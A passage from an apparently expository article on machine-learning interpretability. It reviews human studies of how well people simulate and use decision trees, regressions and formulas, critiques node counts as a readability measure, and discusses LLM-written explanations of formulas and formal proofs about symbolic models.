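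Weights with a large effect on the loss were easier to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of these weights had a reliable rule. The method can also reveal more detail than looking at whole neurons. One neuron in the OpenAI model seemed to detect numbers in general, but its nine input weights included separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

Most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Some may have a clear role that a rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as tracking whether a string is still open. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. To explain how the model closes a string, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim would still have to work out how the weights act together.

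## Can people read and use the resulting models?

Reading a model can mean several things, and researchers test them separately. Take a model that prices a New York apartment at $1,000 per square foot plus $350,000 per bathroom, plus a constant. We can ask a person to:

1. work out by hand what the model will predict for a given apartment (simulation);
2. say how the prediction would change with one more bathroom (a "what if" question);
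3. notice when a prediction is badly wrong;
4. estimate prices better with the model's help than without it.

The first two tasks need only the model. The other two also need some knowledge of apartments, so people might do well on the first two and still fail the others.

### Working through small models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave the first two tasks to 1,000 people recruited online and analysed the answers of 930. Each person worked with a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. The models had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning. For the network and the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing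 would be right half the time.

| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The order is what most researchers would expect, and the 54% for the network was no better than chance. But the 64% for logistic regression is sobering, because a weighted sum of at most five terms is about as simple as a model from a library can be. If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed, only about 27% worked it out.

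Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performs on a given input. A five-step path through one of their trees took 17 operations, and a ten-step path took 32. For all three kinds of model, people took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Only the trees showed a clear drop in accuracy as the number of operations rose, which the paper's abstract doesn't mention. The logistic regressions all had fewer operations than the networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the type of model.

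The kind of complexity may matter as much as the amount. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, but kept only the 52 to 70 in each who passed the practice questions.

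Lage and colleagues found that each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each newly defined concept, a name for a combination of conditions, added about six seconds. Repeating the same conditions in several rules had no significant effect. The figures for lines and concepts aren't fully comparable, because people had to use every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed.

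People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules wrote out a combination of conditions where it was used instead of defining a name for it. If this carries over to formulas, which nobody has tested, models with hidden units would take longer to read, because someone reading an equation learner or a KAN has to keep track of new quantities, h₁, h₂ and so on, before reaching the output.

### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

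The apartment model comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features of each apartment or eight. For nearly all the apartments, the researchers chose ones where the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

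In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced twelve apartments. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, as the researchers had expected. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The model priced ordinary apartments better than the participants did. Using the model improved their estimates, but copying its answers would have improved them more.

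The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raise the prediction by $700,000. People who saw the weights corrected the prediction less than people who didn't, even though they could in principle have noticed this problem. The apartment was invented, so there is no true price to measure errors against. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made larger errors.

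A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing the weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They tested this by warning some of another 800 people that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights again made people less likely to correct the model when they got no warning, but made no significant difference when they did.

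The effect remained when the fourth experiment left out the simulation step, so it can't have arisen only because people who could simulate the model well had already written down its inflated price and then stuck to it.

Despite these results, readable weights may be useful for finding errors. The researchers designed the unusual apartments by looking at the weights and working out where they would go wrong. A formula is probably better suited to that task than to pricing one apartment after another. An engineer who examines a model before anyone uses it has time to look for such cases and can add a warning for them.

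### Two formulas with nine nodes

The models in these experiments were rules, trees, small networks and weighted sums. Work on symbolic regression rarely involves human subjects at all, and usually measures readability by counting nodes. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) reports node counts "to assess interpretability", and *GESR* (2026) uses them for the same reason. Consider two formulas:

2x + 3y + 5

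sin(1/(x + sin(1/y)))

Both formulas have nine nodes. In the first, raising y by 0.01 always raises the output by 0.03. In the second, with x = 2, raising y from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the output from 0.63 to 0.42, but raising y from 0.20 to 0.21 raises the output slightly. Between y = 0 and y = 1, the output changes direction infinitely many times. Most people could answer a "what if" question about the first formula in their heads, but hardly anyone could for the second.

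Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to learn a better measure from people's answers. They put randomly generated formulas into an online quiz, which 334 people took, each answering eight multiple-choice questions. One question asked for the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, which is about −41. Others asked about a formula's general behaviour, such as whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) is defined for every x between −1 and 1. (It isn't, because the sine is negative for most positive x in that range.)

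Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and fitted a weighted sum to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃.

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n₁ the number of operations, n₂ the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines, roots and powers, and n₃ the number of times one of these acts directly on another. An extra sine therefore costs about as much as twenty extra nodes. We can apply the score to the two formulas above and to a pair from the first section, writing the exponential as a power because the quiz had no separate operator for it:

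| Formula | Nodes | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3y + 5 | 9 | 75.3 |
| 7x² + 3x + 5 | 11 | 71.0 |
| sin(1/(x + sin(1/y))) | 9 | 68.0 |
| e^sin(√x) | 5 | 57.4 |

The last formula has the fewest nodes of the four, but the learned score sensibly ranks it lowest. However, the score also puts the nested sines only three points below an ordinary quadratic, which is hard to believe. It treats division like any other arithmetic operation, and it doesn't count the two sines as nested because a division and an addition come between them. Even if it did, the formula would still score 63.5.

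The measure also rests on little data. After merging formulas with the same four counts, Virgolin and colleagues had 73 data points, and the fitted score explained about half of the variation. When they used the score instead of node count to guide a search, the formulas were often slightly longer but had fewer sines and exponentials, and on most data sets they were more accurate at comparable positions on the Pareto front. They consider these formulas more readable, but they judged this by looking at examples and didn't test the formulas on a new group of people.

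### Few tests with experts

Formulas are mainly meant for scientists, engineers and doctors, who know more than people recruited online. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* (Ferguson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends symbolic regression for medicine because it produces readable models. But very few studies from 2024 onwards had experts use such a formula, and apparently none tested KAN plots on readers.

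More often, researchers judge their own formulas. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) judges from the size of its formulas that they "stand a chance of being interpretable", but doesn't try to interpret them. *seqKAN* (2025) argues that a person can look at a KAN's curve and recognise a familiar function. This is plausible for one curve, but Bagrow and Bongard's concrete model has 61. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (2025), mathematicians trained a KAN with a single input and a single curve, and read the curve as roughly −x + c.

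The closest thing to an expert test is Cava Lab's SRBench++ benchmark, in which a domain expert judged formulas from competing programs. The expert looked at each formula, its accuracy, and its behaviour inside and outside the range of the data. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that the expert first had to decide what "interpretable" meant, and had too many formulas to compare them in pairs. Other researchers also can't repeat an expert's judgement on new formulas the way they can recompute a node count.

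*Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024) involved more people, but no formulas. 56 teachers rated explanations of predictions about whether a student would pass a course. They preferred a network that uses only selected inputs for each student to two other designs, one of them an additive model. Ratings measure what people like, which may differ from what helps them. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but did not follow its predictions more closely.

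### Variables that mean something

Even a perfect measure of a formula's structure would leave out its variables. Compare

F = m·a and h₅ = h₂·h₇.

The two formulas have the same expression tree, so they get the same node count and the same learned score. But we can weigh an object and measure a force without using the formula, and we know what else mass and force affect. If h₂ and h₇ are hidden units, we learn only how some unknown quantities are related. The formulas that replaced layers of Qwen had this problem because their variables were principal components that nobody had interpreted.

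*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) asked whether the basic units of an explanation are raw inputs or concepts that mean something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases. Sometimes we can translate one into the other. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) trained networks to find their own variables for physical systems such as pendulums, then used PySR to write these variables as formulas in the standard ones. This works only if people have already named the right variables. The data also included a lava lamp and a flame, which have no standard variables to translate into.

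A named variable can still be hard to use if its units are unfamiliar. Programs often standardise each input, as in the formula for Kepler's planets. Suppose a model of intensive-care patients predicts higher risk when standardised blood pressure falls below −0.9. If the average is 78 mmHg and the standard deviation is 14 mmHg, the threshold is about 65 mmHg, which a doctor can compare with treatment guidelines. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* argues that a readable expression alone is often not enough for clinicians and regulators, who may need thresholds in physical units such as mmHg.

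### When software does the reading

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their sparse circuits, an obvious reason to have software do the reading. De França and Kronberger built their query tool partly because users find it burdensome to go through hundreds of formulas. AI systems might even read models far too large for any person. If so, a model wouldn't need to be short, but we would need a way to check the AI system's explanation of it.

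*Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) proposes a way to check explanations of formulas. One language model explains a formula in words, and a second turns the explanation back into a formula. A program then compares the two formulas at 200 random points. If they differ at any point by more than 2% of the standard deviation of the data, the first model writes a more detailed explanation, up to a fifth level of detail.

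In 250 runs with formulas of 3 to 17 nodes, 84% of the explanations eventually passed. Longer formulas needed somewhat more detail, but node count accounted for only about 8% of the variation (correlation 0.28). Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, filled both roles, and a current model would probably fail less often.

An explanation can pass this check without being useful to people. The second model can't recover a formula's coefficients unless the explanation contains them, so some explanations may do little more than restate the formula in words. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave a study with human readers to future work. An explanation can also be faithful to a wrong formula. On one data set, PySR always returned x₁x₂ although the true formula was √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²), and every explanation of x₁x₂ passed.

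A short formula still has an advantage when software analyzes it, because the software can prove properties for all inputs instead of testing a sample. For example, it can use algebra to prove that swapping the two charges in Coulomb's law never changes the force. With a neural network trained on the same data, we would usually have to test many pairs of charges and assume that the rest behave the same way.

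Derivatives are another case. For F = kq₁q₂/r²,

dF/dr = −2F/r,

so increasing the distance by 1% reduces the force by about 2%, whatever the charges and the distance. Software can also compute the slope of a network exactly, but normally for one input at a time, which answers one "what if" question and not all of them.

We can also find guaranteed limits on a formula's output by replacing each variable with its range. Take the growth law x − x², with x between 0 and 1. Both x and x² lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. This is correct but too cautious, because the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same x. If we rewrite the law as

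¼ − (x − ½)²,

x appears only once, and the same method gives the exact range, from 0 to ¼. This proves that the population in this model never shrinks while x is between 0 and 1. The method works for networks too, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and there is usually no convenient way to rewrite the network.

Long symbolic models lose much of this advantage. Lee and colleagues found that their solver could not finish checking a Transformer Program on inputs of length eight. If the model is a distilled formula, a proof also covers only the formula, not the network it came from. Extending a proven limit to the network would require also proving how far the two can differ, which requires analysing the network itself.
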